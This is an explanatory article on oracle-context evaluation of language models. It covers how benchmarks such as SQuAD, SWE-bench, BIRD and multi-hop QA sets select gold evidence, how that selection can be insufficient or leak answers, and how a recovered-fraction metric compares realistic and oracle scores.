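# Oracle-context evaluation of language models: what restricting the provided context measures and what it hides

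## What is oracle-context evaluation, and why do benchmarks use it?

Oracle-context evaluation tests a language model by giving it only the information its task needs. The test makers use the known answer to choose this material, such as the paragraphs that support an answer or the source files that a programmer changed to fix a bug. The model then answers the question or writes the fix without having to search for the material itself. The word "oracle" refers to the test makers' advance knowledge of the answer, which no search method in real use would have.

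A language model can draw on what it learnt in training and on the text in its input. The context window limits the length of that input, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A library or a large program is usually far longer than the window, and even when it fits, the user pays for every token. Many working systems therefore put a search step, called retrieval, before the model. The component that selects the text is the retriever, and the model that answers from it is the reader.

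A common choice of retriever is BM25, a keyword-search formula with roots in the 1970s and 1980s. For a query $Q$ with the words $q_1, \dots, q_n$, it gives each document $D$ the score

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word $q_i$ occurs in the document $D$, $|D|$ is the document's length and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain, so a match on "dishwasher" adds more to the score than a match on "the". Whoever sets up the search chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$. A higher $k_1$ lets repeated occurrences of a word keep raising the score for longer, and a higher $b$ lowers the scores of long documents more. BM25 only matches words, so expressing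 the same idea in different words doesn't raise a document's score.

### The four conditions

Suppose a household keeps 400 scanned pages of receipts, manuals and warranty leaflets in one folder, and someone asks a model when the dishwasher's warranty expires. The model needs only two of those pages to answer. The dishwasher's leaflet gives the term as two years from purchase, and the shop's receipt gives the purchase date.

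In the no-context condition, the model receives only the question. It may reply that such warranties usually last a year or two, but it has no information about when the household bought the machine. Its score is called the no-context baseline, or closed-book score, and indicates how much of a test the model can pass using prior knowledge and luck.

With oracle context, the model gets the leaflet and the receipt. These pages are the gold evidence, the material that the test's makers marked as supporting the right answer. The model must still take the date from one page and the term from the other and add them together.

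With retrieved context, a BM25 search on the question's words selects perhaps five pages. The dishwasher's leaflet will probably rank high, and the refrigerator's may too, because it uses the word "warranty" so often. The receipt could easily be missing, because it lists a model number and a price but contains neither "dishwasher" nor "warranty". Without the receipt, even an excellent reader can only guess the answer.

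With full context, the model gets all 400 pages, including the two that the task needs. The other 398 are distractors, meaning unneeded material, and one of them gives a five-year term for a different machine.

In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) runs all four conditions on the same questions, because two systems that both score 60% with documents may score 10% and 50% without them. Many benchmarks run only two or three of the conditions.

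### From reading tests to open search

Oracle-context evaluation grew out of reading-comprehension tests, which researchers have given to computers since at least 1999, when Hirschman and colleagues collected 600 questions written for schoolchildren in the third to sixth grades. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made the format large enough to train models that need a lot of data. Paid online workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted each answer in the text, producing 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. The system being tested receives each question with the paragraph it was written about, which would now be called an oracle context.

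A year later, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, objected that tests of this kind assume somebody has already found the relevant text, which is unrealistic for a system meant to answer questions on any topic. Their system, DrQA, received SQuAD questions without the paragraphs and had to search 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles. Its retriever compared the question with each article by weighted counts of words and word pairs (TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25) and returned five articles. Its reader, a small neural network by present standards, then marked a span in them as the answer.

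The oracle gap is the difference between a score with oracle context and a score on the same tasks under a more realistic condition. DrQA's scores are dated, but they are an early and clear example. Its reader matched a reference answer exactly on 69.5% of the questions when given the right paragraph, and on 49.4% when given the right article but not the paragraph. With all of Wikipedia to search, DrQA scored 27.1%. The oracle gap between the first and last of these scores is 42.4 points.

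Researchers have disagreed about what caused that gap. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) puts it down largely to errors by the retriever. That seems too simple. About 20 of the points had already gone when the reader had the right article in hand, so a failed search through Wikipedia cannot explain them. For 77.8% of the questions, moreover, the retriever did return an article with the answer in it. If the remaining 22.2% were of average difficulty for the reader, losing them would cost about 15 points. (The true cost could be higher, because an article counted as a success whenever the answer's words appeared in it, even by coincidence.)

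To explain the gap in DrQA's scores, Chen and colleagues pointed to sentences on the right topic that misled the reader model, and to the questions. Crowdworkers wrote these with a paragraph in front of them, so some make little sense without it. For example, nobody can tell which faculty is meant in the SQuAD question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" without seeing the paragraph. Removing the paragraph adds a search but also makes some questions ambiguous, so part of the gap comes from the way the test was built.

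### SWE-bench and the files behind the fix

The same problem arises on a larger scale in software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can fix bugs and add features in real programs. Its creators collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. It succeeds if the patch applies and all the relevant tests pass.

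Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to show the model, because a whole repository would not fit in its input. The repositories average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. At the time, ChatGPT-3.5 could take in 16,385 tokens, GPT-4 32,768 and Claude 2 100,000. An issue averages 195 words, and the reference fix, which the project's own developers accepted, edits an average of 1.7 files and 32.8 lines. Jimenez and colleagues tried two ways of choosing files. In the realistic setting, they used BM25 to rank files by relevance to the issue and included the top files up to a fixed input limit. In the "oracle" setting, they gave the model every file that the reference fix had edited.

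The paper also tests a narrower variant, "oracle-collapsed", which keeps only the lines the fix changed in each file, plus 15 lines on either side. The scores below are percentages of issues resolved and come from the earlier version of the paper, which reports the BM25 and oracle scores side by side.

| Model | BM25 | Oracle files | Oracle-collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96 | 4.80 | 5.9 |
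| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70 | 4.00 | not reported |

A later revision moves the plain oracle scores to an appendix and adds a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, which scores 3.79% with BM25 and 9.39% in the collapsed setting. Claude 2's scores are the same in both versions, apart from rounding. Because of the expense, GPT-4 was tested on only a random quarter of the tasks with BM25 and oracle files, so the scores in its row are not all directly comparable.

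Claude 2 solved about 45 issues with files retrieved by BM25 and about 110 with the oracle files. Jimenez and colleagues report that, at a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 found none of the edited files in almost half of the tasks. The further rise with collapsed files is more surprising, since the model gets less information. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models struggled to pick out the faulty lines even inside the right files. Finding the files, functions or lines to change is called localization, and collapsing the files does most of it for the model. A small part of the rise may have come from Claude 2 producing patches for more tasks, 2,242 with collapsed files compared with 2,138 with whole files, probably because more of the prompts fitted its context window. At a success rate near 5%, those 104 extra tasks would account for about five of the 26 or so extra solutions.

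Jimenez and colleagues attached two caveats to the oracle setting. It is less realistic than a search, because an engineer starting on an issue does not know in advance which files will need editing. The edited files may also not be enough, because their code calls other code that the model cannot see. Revealing which files to edit makes the task easier than the real job, but withholding the code they depend on can make it harder.

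All of these scores are very low by present standards. Agents, which are models run in a loop with tools, can now search and edit a repository on their own. SWE-agent, the first agent according to SWE-bench's website, scored 12.47%. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that uses a 500-task subset checked by human experts. Some of that rise may come from memorization, since OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) found that the subset had leaked into training data. It also found that some of the subset's tests were flawed.

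### Reasons for the design

The simplest reason for using oracle context was that whole repositories didn't fit in models' context windows. Even the oracle files alone fitted ChatGPT-3.5's window in only 58.1% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 96.4% for Claude 2. Windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some cases millions, which weakens this reason but doesn't remove it. *On The Importance of Reasoning for Context Retrieval in Repository-Level Code Editing* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) used repositories that averaged 186,000 lines and 1.4 million tokens. With the same number of tokens per line, an average SWE-bench repository would have about 3.3 million tokens, more than three times the size of a one-million-token window.

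Cost is the other practical consideration. Jimenez and colleagues warned that running their benchmark could be slow and expensive, and they released a subset of 300 tasks, SWE-bench Lite, partly for that reason. One of their oracle prompts, for a bug in the documentation generator Sphinx, was 20,882 tokens long. An agent that has to find the relevant code itself uses far more. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task, at $1.29 per task, although some strong models now cost a few cents. An oracle context is also easy to prepare and reuse. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark on making existing code run faster, stores the files that the developers changed in the dataset itself, so a test run only has to load them. Its BM25 condition has to index and search the repository during the run.

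The scientific argument for oracle context is that it rules out the search for files as a cause of failure. When a system that searches and then writes code fails, the final score does not show which step went wrong, and Kovrigin and colleagues complain that most work on repositories reports only such end-to-end scores. In the Sphinx bug, for example, a documentation heading was wrongly formatted when a certain setting was on. The model, SWE-Llama, had the right file and edited the right function, so retrieval did not cause its failure. It wrote the function as if the setting were always on, and a test with the setting off caught the mistake.

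*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) applies this logic in finer steps. It gives a model the same problems with the instructions alone, with the key concepts needed to solve them, with clean documents from which the model must extract those concepts, and with the same documents among distractors. If the score rises when the concepts are provided, the model had lacked knowledge. If the score falls when documents replace the concepts, the model is failing to extract them. A further fall when distractors are added is due to noise. The input format and scoring stay the same throughout, so they can't explain the differences.

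Oracle context also lets researchers compare models without tying the result to one retriever. Even BM25 baselines differ from paper to paper. SWE-Opt sets $k_1$ to 1.0 and $b$ to 0.3, whereas *CodeGrep* (2026), which trains a search agent for code, uses 1.5 and 0.75 for its BM25 baseline. The amount of text varies even more. Jimenez and colleagues let BM25 fill between 13,000 and 50,000 tokens, while Kovrigin and colleagues took the top few documents until they had at least 500 tokens.

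Researchers also disagree about which kind of retriever is best. Jimenez and colleagues rejected dense retrieval, which compares texts by learned representations of their meaning, because they considered it ill-suited to long code files and plain-English queries. But in *PatchRecall* (2026), a dense retriever found more of the edited files in SWE-bench Verified than BM25 or TF-IDF did at every search depth. On Wikipedia, Chen and colleagues got worse results from BM25 than from their own word-pair method. A model's score with retrieved context therefore depends on the choice of retriever as well as on the model.

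These choices can badly distort a comparison between models. With BM25, Claude 2 resolved almost three times as many issues as SWE-Llama 13b, but with oracle files the two were close, at 4.8% and 4.0%. The oracle results aren't neutral either. Jimenez and colleagues had trained SWE-Llama on oracle contexts, where every file needs a change, and they suspected that this training hurt it when BM25 supplied files that should stay as they were. The oracle setting is also biased because its list of files comes from one developer's fix, while any patch that passes the tests counts, even if it changes a different file.

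## How is the minimal context chosen, and what can go wrong?

The makers of a benchmark decide what context a task needs. They usually start from one known solution and work backwards to the material behind it, though two careful people can choose different material. The context won't support the answer if they include too little, and it will reveal part of the answer if they follow the solution too closely.

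Suppose the treasurer of a swimming club asks a model how much Ana owes for June. The attendance log shows that Ana came five times. On the price list, a session is £6 for adults and £4 for students, and the membership list records Ana as a student. Under the club's rules, every member's fifth session in a month is free. Ana therefore owes £16, for four sessions at £4 each.

An annotator who knows Ana might mark only the log and the price list. With those two pages, a competent model would probably charge for five adult sessions and answer £30. The benchmark would record a reasoning failure, although the model could reach £16 only by luck. All four pages together are an adequate context because they support only one answer and the model still has to combine them.

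A context that included the treasurer's draft invoice, "4 × student rate", would leak, because the model would only have to multiply. A leak is harder to spot if the annotator keeps all four pages but trims the price list to the one line that the solution uses. The only price left is then £4, so the model gets the rate right without checking whether Ana is a student.

### From whole pages to structured records

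A whole source document is the coarsest common choice. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables. One asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a certain choreography award when he was both performer and choreographer. In the oracle condition, the model gets the page the annotator used. It no longer has to recall the facts or find the page, but it must still locate the table, pick the rows that meet the conditions and list the answers.

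Scores, which fall for both missing and invented items, rose from 34.6 to 84.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.3 to 37.6 for the much smaller Ministral 3 3B. When the oracle context is a whole page, a low score can still come from failing to find the relevant part of it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also capped the page at 400,000 or 800,000 characters for models with downloadable weights, so the models didn't all get the same amount of text, and a very long page could lose its table.

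Evaluators can also provide passages rather than whole articles. SQuAD supplied a paragraph with each question, so the model didn't have to find the right article or search within it. When a question needs several passages and the model receives exactly those, it doesn't have to work out how many facts to combine.

In formal proof, software can extract the needed material from an existing solution. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is a large library of theorems proved in it. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) tested a tool that passes Lean problems to Vampire, an automated theorem prover rather than a language model. For each of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, they extracted the premises (the other theorems that the original proof uses directly) and gave them to the prover. The tool proved 96,289 of the theorems (49%),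 with ten seconds for each.

The premise list meant that the prover didn't have to search the library for useful theorems, and Bodingbauer and Kovács state that their test does not measure that search. The prover still had to find out how the premises fit together. Besides the listed premises, it could use simplification rules and other background facts from the library, which in some cases already contained an equivalent theorem.

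Benchmark makers can also change the form of the information. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) contains 24 fictional case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. A program first generates a structured record of each case, with timed events, pieces of evidence, and links from each conclusion to its supporting evidence. A language model then turns the record into a narrative. Systems normally work from the narrative. In the oracle condition they get the record instead, and GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 53.7%.

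GPT-5.1 used about 78,600 tokens per question with this oracle context, the record, and 64,600 with the full narrative, so a shorter context cannot explain the gain. With the record, the model doesn't have to interpret prose or work out which facts depend on which. Some questions ask which conclusions no longer hold when a piece of evidence turns out to be unsound. The record already contains these dependencies, so its makers have done part of the reasoning for the model as well as the searching. The best accuracy on these questions was 81.8% with the record and 18.2% with the narrative.

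On simpler questions about the order and timing of events, the best accuracy was 23.5% with the record and 35.3% with the narrative. The two models tested in both conditions each did worse with the record. Arya attributes this to the loss of narrative detail. But he also writes that every answer can be derived from the underlying structure, so the record's format may be a better explanation than missing facts.

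### Insufficient contexts

An annotator who knows the answer tends to mark the text for one way of reaching it and then stop. The marked text may leave out background that seemed obvious, such as Ana's student status, or use two names for one person without making the link clear. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football database that stores the "2016 season" as "2015/2016". A model that lacks this information can interpret the question correctly and still find no matches.

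Annotators also leave out other material that would support the same answer. The oracle context still contains enough to reach the answer, but the omission distorts retrieval scores that use the marked passages as the answer key, because a retriever gets no credit for finding a different but equally good source.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave a precise definition of sufficiency. Take a question $Q$ and a context $C$. The context is sufficient exactly when

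$$\exists A' \text{ such that } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C.$$

A sufficient context must include the facts that connect the question to its answer. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

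The definition of sufficient context does not mention the reference answer, so it can be used in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet. But it also counts a context as sufficient if it gives a definite false answer. People who build an oracle context already know the right answer, so they need a stricter definition that requires the context to support it.

To apply the definition to many questions, Joren and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge each question-context pair, with one worked example in the prompt. Its judgments matched the human labels on 93% of 115 test pairs, compared with 80.9% for checking whether the context contained the words of the reference answer. That check fails when the words appear by coincidence or when the context supports the answer in different words.

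They then ran the judge on three sets of questions. One was Musique, where each question requires combining two to four facts and comes with a fixed set of 20 text snippets. The judge labelled 55.4% of the Musique contexts insufficient, which is surprisingly high given that the dataset supplies them. Some of these labels may be the judge's errors, since none of the 115 test pairs came from Musique.

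When the context was insufficient, models answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. On the rest, they either abstained (declined to answer) or gave a wrong answer, often when they should have abstained. Having some text seemed to make them more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no context, but on only 18.6% when given retrieved text, which was often insufficient.

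Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. Some questions allow only yes or no, so a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the model has to combine the context with what it learned in training. For example, one question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to recall those.

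A correct answer from a strong model therefore doesn't prove that the context is sufficient. Nor does a wrong answer prove that it is insufficient, because the models also made mistakes when the context was sufficient.

### Leakage from the selection

Context selected using the solution nearly always reveals something about that solution. In SWE-bench, the list of edited files shows where the fix belongs, and the number of files is a clue to its size. A list of the premises used in a proof reveals part of the proof. Benchmark designers may intend this, for example to test whether a model can write a fix once it knows where to work, but it becomes a problem when the context reveals more than the step they meant to skip.

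*SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the best possible selection of code from other files could help in code completion, where a model writes the body of a function from its name, its description and the rest of the file. The oracle selector is an agent that reads the true function body, explores the repository and picks out useful code. The model that writes the function sees the selection but never the true body. Because the selector could copy out the answer, Ma and colleagues discard any block that copies or paraphrases the function.

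The evaluation covered 980 functions from 11 software projects. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote a function that passed the tests in 16.2% of cases with no code from other files, 17.6% with code retrieved by BM25, and 40.2% with the oracle selection.

The filter catches copies of the function but not all the traces it leaves elsewhere. In a finished repository, other files already call the function and test files check its results. Ma and colleagues call this problem future context leakage and illustrate it with a function called `save`. After they delete it, another file still imports it, calls it under a comment about saving to disk, and prints "saved". A programmer writing `save` for the first time would have none of these clues.

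The paper tests its own method, SpecAgent, on repositories from which another agent has removed all traces of the function while keeping the rest of the program working. SpecAgent then prepares its context without seeing the function, and it reached 27.9% with Qwen3-8B. Searching the uncleaned repository instead raised the score to 30.9%, and with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B it raised the score from 28.0% to 34.3%. The oracle selector also worked in the uncleaned repository, so its 40.2% reflects both well-chosen code and clues from code that should not exist yet. The difference from SpecAgent's 27.9% therefore overstates what better selection alone could achieve.

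### BIRD's hints

Written explanations can leak too. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions in plain English about 95 databases. The model must translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It succeeds if its query returns the same result as the reference query.

Many questions come with a hand-written hint, which Li and colleagues call external knowledge evidence. A hint may give a formula or synonym, define a specialist term, or explain a code in the data, such as `pos = C` for a basketball player who plays center. The annotators who wrote the reference queries recorded the outside knowledge they had used, so the hints come from the solutions. Experts then corrected any hint that was wrong or insufficient for writing the query.

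The first two rows below come from Li and colleagues and use BIRD's hidden test set. The other rows come from *SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) and use the public development set. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Who or what writes the query | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.88 | 54.89 |
| Humans | 72.37 | 92.96 |
| DAIL-SQL (uses GPT-4) | 35.46 | 56.32 |
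| RSL-SQL (uses GPT-4o) | 54.50 | 65.78 |
| CodeS-15B | 44.39 | 55.35 |

The human results are the best argument for the hints. The hints raised the scores of data engineers and database students by about 20 points, as much as they raised GPT-4's. These people presumably knew SQL well but lacked information about the data. A score without hints therefore partly measures how well a person or model guesses the meaning of unexplained codes.

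In *DIVER*, Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that the hints often contain pieces of the reference query, which they call answer leakage. One question asks for the highest eligible free rate (the share of pupils eligible for free school meals) in Alameda County. The hint defines this rate as the column `Free Meal Count (K-12)` divided by the column `Enrollment (K-12)`, and the reference query contains the same division. Without the hint, the model would have to find the columns among many others and work out the formula.

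Both sides have a point, because a single hint can both explain a term and name the columns it refers to. A user might well explain what "eligible free rate" means, but would rarely know the exact column names. Rewriting the hints as definitions in ordinary language would still supply the missing knowledge but leave the model to find the matching columns.

Yun and Lee tried to recover the same knowledge without human help. They argue that most kinds of hint, apart from the formulas, restate facts already in the database or its description files. Their system searches these sources and writes its own hints. CodeS-15B scored up to 57.69% with the automatic hints, slightly more than with the hand-written ones. With RSL-SQL, however, the automatic hints gave only about a third of the benefit of the hand-written ones. The hand-written hints evidently contain something that the search missed, but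 we can't tell from the scores how much of it is real knowledge and how much is leaked from the query.

Training on hints can also make a model depend on them. In a test that Nan and colleagues designed to be free of leakage, a 7-billion-parameter CodeS model trained with hints scored 41.72% without them, down from 57.17% with them. A version trained without hints scored 44.98%.

Most published scores were achieved with these hints. Nan and colleagues found that only 5 of the 52 methods on the leaderboard had reported a result without them. The official BIRD leaderboard does mark the use of hints in a column called "Oracle Knowledge". The top score has since risen to 80.04%, for Google's Gemini-SQL2, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

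Yun and Lee found errors in 105 of the 1,534 development hints, including one that gave a database value as "restricted" instead of "Restricted". Correcting the 105 hints raised CodeS-15B's score on those questions from 44.76% to 54.29%. Yun and Lee also count 148 missing hints as defects. That may be too harsh, since Li and colleagues recorded a hint only where the annotator had used outside knowledge.

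Another solution is to make the system look for the knowledge in a source that a real user would have. Zhou and colleagues replaced BIRD's hints with a collection of past queries on the same database, and marked which parts of which queries each new task needs. Their best system answered 60.95% of 1,393 tasks when it searched the past queries itself, and did significantly better when the marked queries replaced its search results. This oracle context still contains parts of the answer, because Zhou and colleagues built each task by recombining parts of old queries. But an organization would plausibly have those old queries before anyone asked the question.

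### Checks for a benchmark maker

The most direct way to check whether the context is sufficient is to have people who have not seen the answer try to answer the question from it. For RECON, three people independently answered each of 200 sampled questions, and their majority answer matched the reference in 86.3% of cases. They also rated the evidence as sufficient for 91.8% of the questions. Each mismatch is worth inspecting because it could come from a missing fact, an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. For larger sets, a model can check the contexts first, as in the study by Joren and colleagues, and people can then review the ones it rejects.

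The maker can test whether each piece is needed by removing one at a time and checking whether the answer still follows. In the swimming-club example, removing the membership list leaves two possible prices, so the list is necessary. If the answer still follows without a page, that page is either a distractor or one of two alternative sources. In the second case, the maker can record both sources as valid evidence so that a retriever gets credit for finding either.

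Questions that models can answer without any context are poor tests of the context's quality. Arya put all 1,604 RECON questions to three models with no case file and removed the 190 that at least two of them answered correctly.

To check for leakage, a benchmark maker can compare the wording of the context with the wording of the solution. This will catch copied formulas and code, but not clues like the `save` function's callers. To remove those clues, the maker has to restore the material to its state before the solution existed. Bodingbauer and Kovács rebuilt the Lean library as it stood just before each theorem, and rejected any proof that relied on the theorem itself. A benchmark maker could also give the model only the names of the selected files or premises. Any rise in score over the no-context baseline would then come from the names.

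Finally, someone has to check the annotations. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, built an agent that tests each BIRD annotation by running queries on the database, and had human experts review its reports. They found errors of some kind in 52.8% of a 498-question subset. One hint equated grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.

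They then corrected a separate sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems on it. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The agent found many errors that an earlier expert review had missed. But about one in six of its reports on the subset was a false alarm, so the experts still had to make the final decisions.

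## What exactly does the oracle score measure, and is it a ceiling?

The oracle score is a model's success rate when it is given one particular selection of material. Even when the selection is sound, the score includes tasks that the model could have done without that material. It also doesn't measure how much of the benefit would remain if the material came from a real search. To measure both, we need two more scores from the same model on the same tasks, one without the material and one with the results of a real search.

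Let $S_{\text{no}}$ be the score with no context, $S_{\text{oracle}}$ the score with oracle context, and $S_c$ the score under a realistic condition $c$, such as retrieved or full context. The gain over no context is $S_c - S_{\text{no}}$, and the oracle gap is $S_{\text{oracle}} - S_c$. Together they add up to the whole benefit of the oracle context. The recovered fraction is the share of that benefit that the realistic condition achieves:

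$$R_c=\frac{S_c-S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}}-S_{\text{no}}}$$

Suppose systems A and B both score 0.60 with retrieved documents and 0.80 with oracle context. Without documents, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.50. Retrieval raised A's score by 0.50 of a possible 0.70, so its $R$ is 0.71. It raised B's by 0.10 of a possible 0.30, so B's $R$ is 0.33. Most of B's score comes from what it can answer without documents, and its search adds little.

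The oracle gap is 0.20 for both systems, so it doesn't show this difference. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) recommends the gap as a common reference across systems because it accounts for differences between their pipelines, but it doesn't account for differences in prior knowledge. The gain alone can also mislead. In Xia's example, two systems both gain 0.30 from their documents, but oracle context would have raised one system's score by 0.40 and the other's by 0.80, so their recovered fractions are 0.75 and 0.38.

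All of these scores are available for some current models. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF documents. The oracle context consists of images of the pages that human annotators marked as supporting the answer. In the retrieved condition, the model gets the three pages that a search ranks highest. The scores below are percentages, with half credit for partly correct answers, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

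| Model | No context | Top three pages | All pages | Oracle pages | $R$, top three | $R$, all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 | 39.1 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Gemma has the highest $R$ for the top three pages and by far the lowest score. The right pages help it only a little, so it can't lose much when search results replace them. A high $R$ therefore doesn't mean that a system is good, and anyone who reports it should report the three scores as well.

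The table also makes retrieval look somewhat better than it is. Each chart question concerns a one-page document, so the model gets the same page in every condition except the one without context. Sourati and colleagues also used one retriever for Gemma and Gemini and another for GPT-6 Astra and Claude. In the "all pages" condition, the models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, rather than reading them as one long input.

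### Xia's experiment

Xia's study is the most thorough attempt to measure $R$. It tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B. Each model answered 900 questions under all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 answers. For 200 of the questions, a program generated the text and planted the evidence in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Another 200 came from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages.

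In the retrieved condition, a keyword search selected three chunks of the full text. Xia scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference. The table shows two of the models, with $R$ calculated from the average scores.

| Model and questions | No context | Retrieved | Full | Oracle | $R$, retrieved | $R$, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
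| Qwen3-14B, synthetic | 0.008 | 0.993 | 0.526 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.558 | 0.689 | 0.795 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.274 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.735 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B, synthetic | 0.022 | 0.995 | 0.621 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B, HotpotQA | 0.352 | 0.592 | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.278 | 0.409 | 0.625 | 0.799 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

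On the synthetic questions, retrieval recovered nearly all the benefit of oracle context, while full context recovered only a little over half. On both multi-hop sets, full context did better than retrieval. The other three models showed the same reversal.

The likely reason is that the keyword search often missed part of the evidence for multi-hop questions. Its three chunks included every supporting passage for only 54% of the HotpotQA questions and 37% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Better retrieval narrowed the difference. When Xia had a second model rerank a larger pool of candidates, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.657 on HotpotQA, slightly more than its 0.649 with full context. So full context led there partly because the search in the main comparison was weak.

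A separate run with 3,200 synthetic questions tested the effect of length on three of the models. With full context, Qwen3-14B's $R$ fell from 0.98 at 4,000 tokens to 0.62 at 8,000, 0.30 at 16,000 and 0.15 at 32,000. Over the same range, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 1.00 to 0.16 and Gemma3-12B from 0.79 to 0.16. With retrieved chunks, all three models' results hardly changed. Results also depended on the position of the evidence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B recovered nothing when the evidence was in the first 80% of the input, about half when it was in the next 10%, and everything when it was in the last 10%.

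Xia attributes the fall to the models' difficulty in finding and using evidence in long inputs, but truncated inputs would also fit the numbers closely. Multiplying Qwen3-14B's $R$ by the input length gives about 4,900 tokens at 8,000 and 4,800 at both 16,000 and 32,000. A model that received only the last 4,800 or so tokens of every input would produce the same figures, including the pattern by position.

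Xia reports setting the context window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented such a cut at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Still, it would be worth checking how many tokens reached the models before attributing the fall to how well they read. A cut would also have lowered the full-context scores in the synthetic rows of the table above.

### Averages and invalid groups

For Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, the average scores give an $R$ of 0.785 with full context and 0.520 with retrieval. Xia reports 0.787 and 0.557. Xia sorted the 200 questions into 38 groups by properties such as question type, calculated $R$ for each group, limited it to between 0 and 1, and averaged the groups with equal weight.

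Averaging $R$ across groups usually gives a different result from computing $R$ on the average scores. Suppose one group scores 0.2 without context, 0.5 with retrieval and 0.8 with the oracle, so its $R$ is 0.5. Another group scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so its $R$ is 1. The average of the two $R$ values is 0.75, but computing $R$ on the average scores gives 0.57, because the group with the larger gap between its no-context and oracle scores gets more weight.

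The choice of method makes little difference on HotpotQA but matters more on 2WikiMultiHopQA. There, Qwen3-14B scores 0.53 with full context and 0.37 with retrieval under Xia's group method, compared with 0.62 and 0.27 in the table. Full context scores higher either way, but its lead is 0.16 under the group method and 0.35 in the table.

Xia also had to leave out 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups for Qwen3-14B, because oracle context had not raised the score there. These groups were all comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. A model can often guess the answer, since the question names both candidates. In the excluded groups, Qwen3-14B scored 0.742 with no context, 0.703 with oracle context and 0.825 with retrieved text. Retrieval raised the score, but the formula would give an $R$ of about −2.1 because its denominator is negative.

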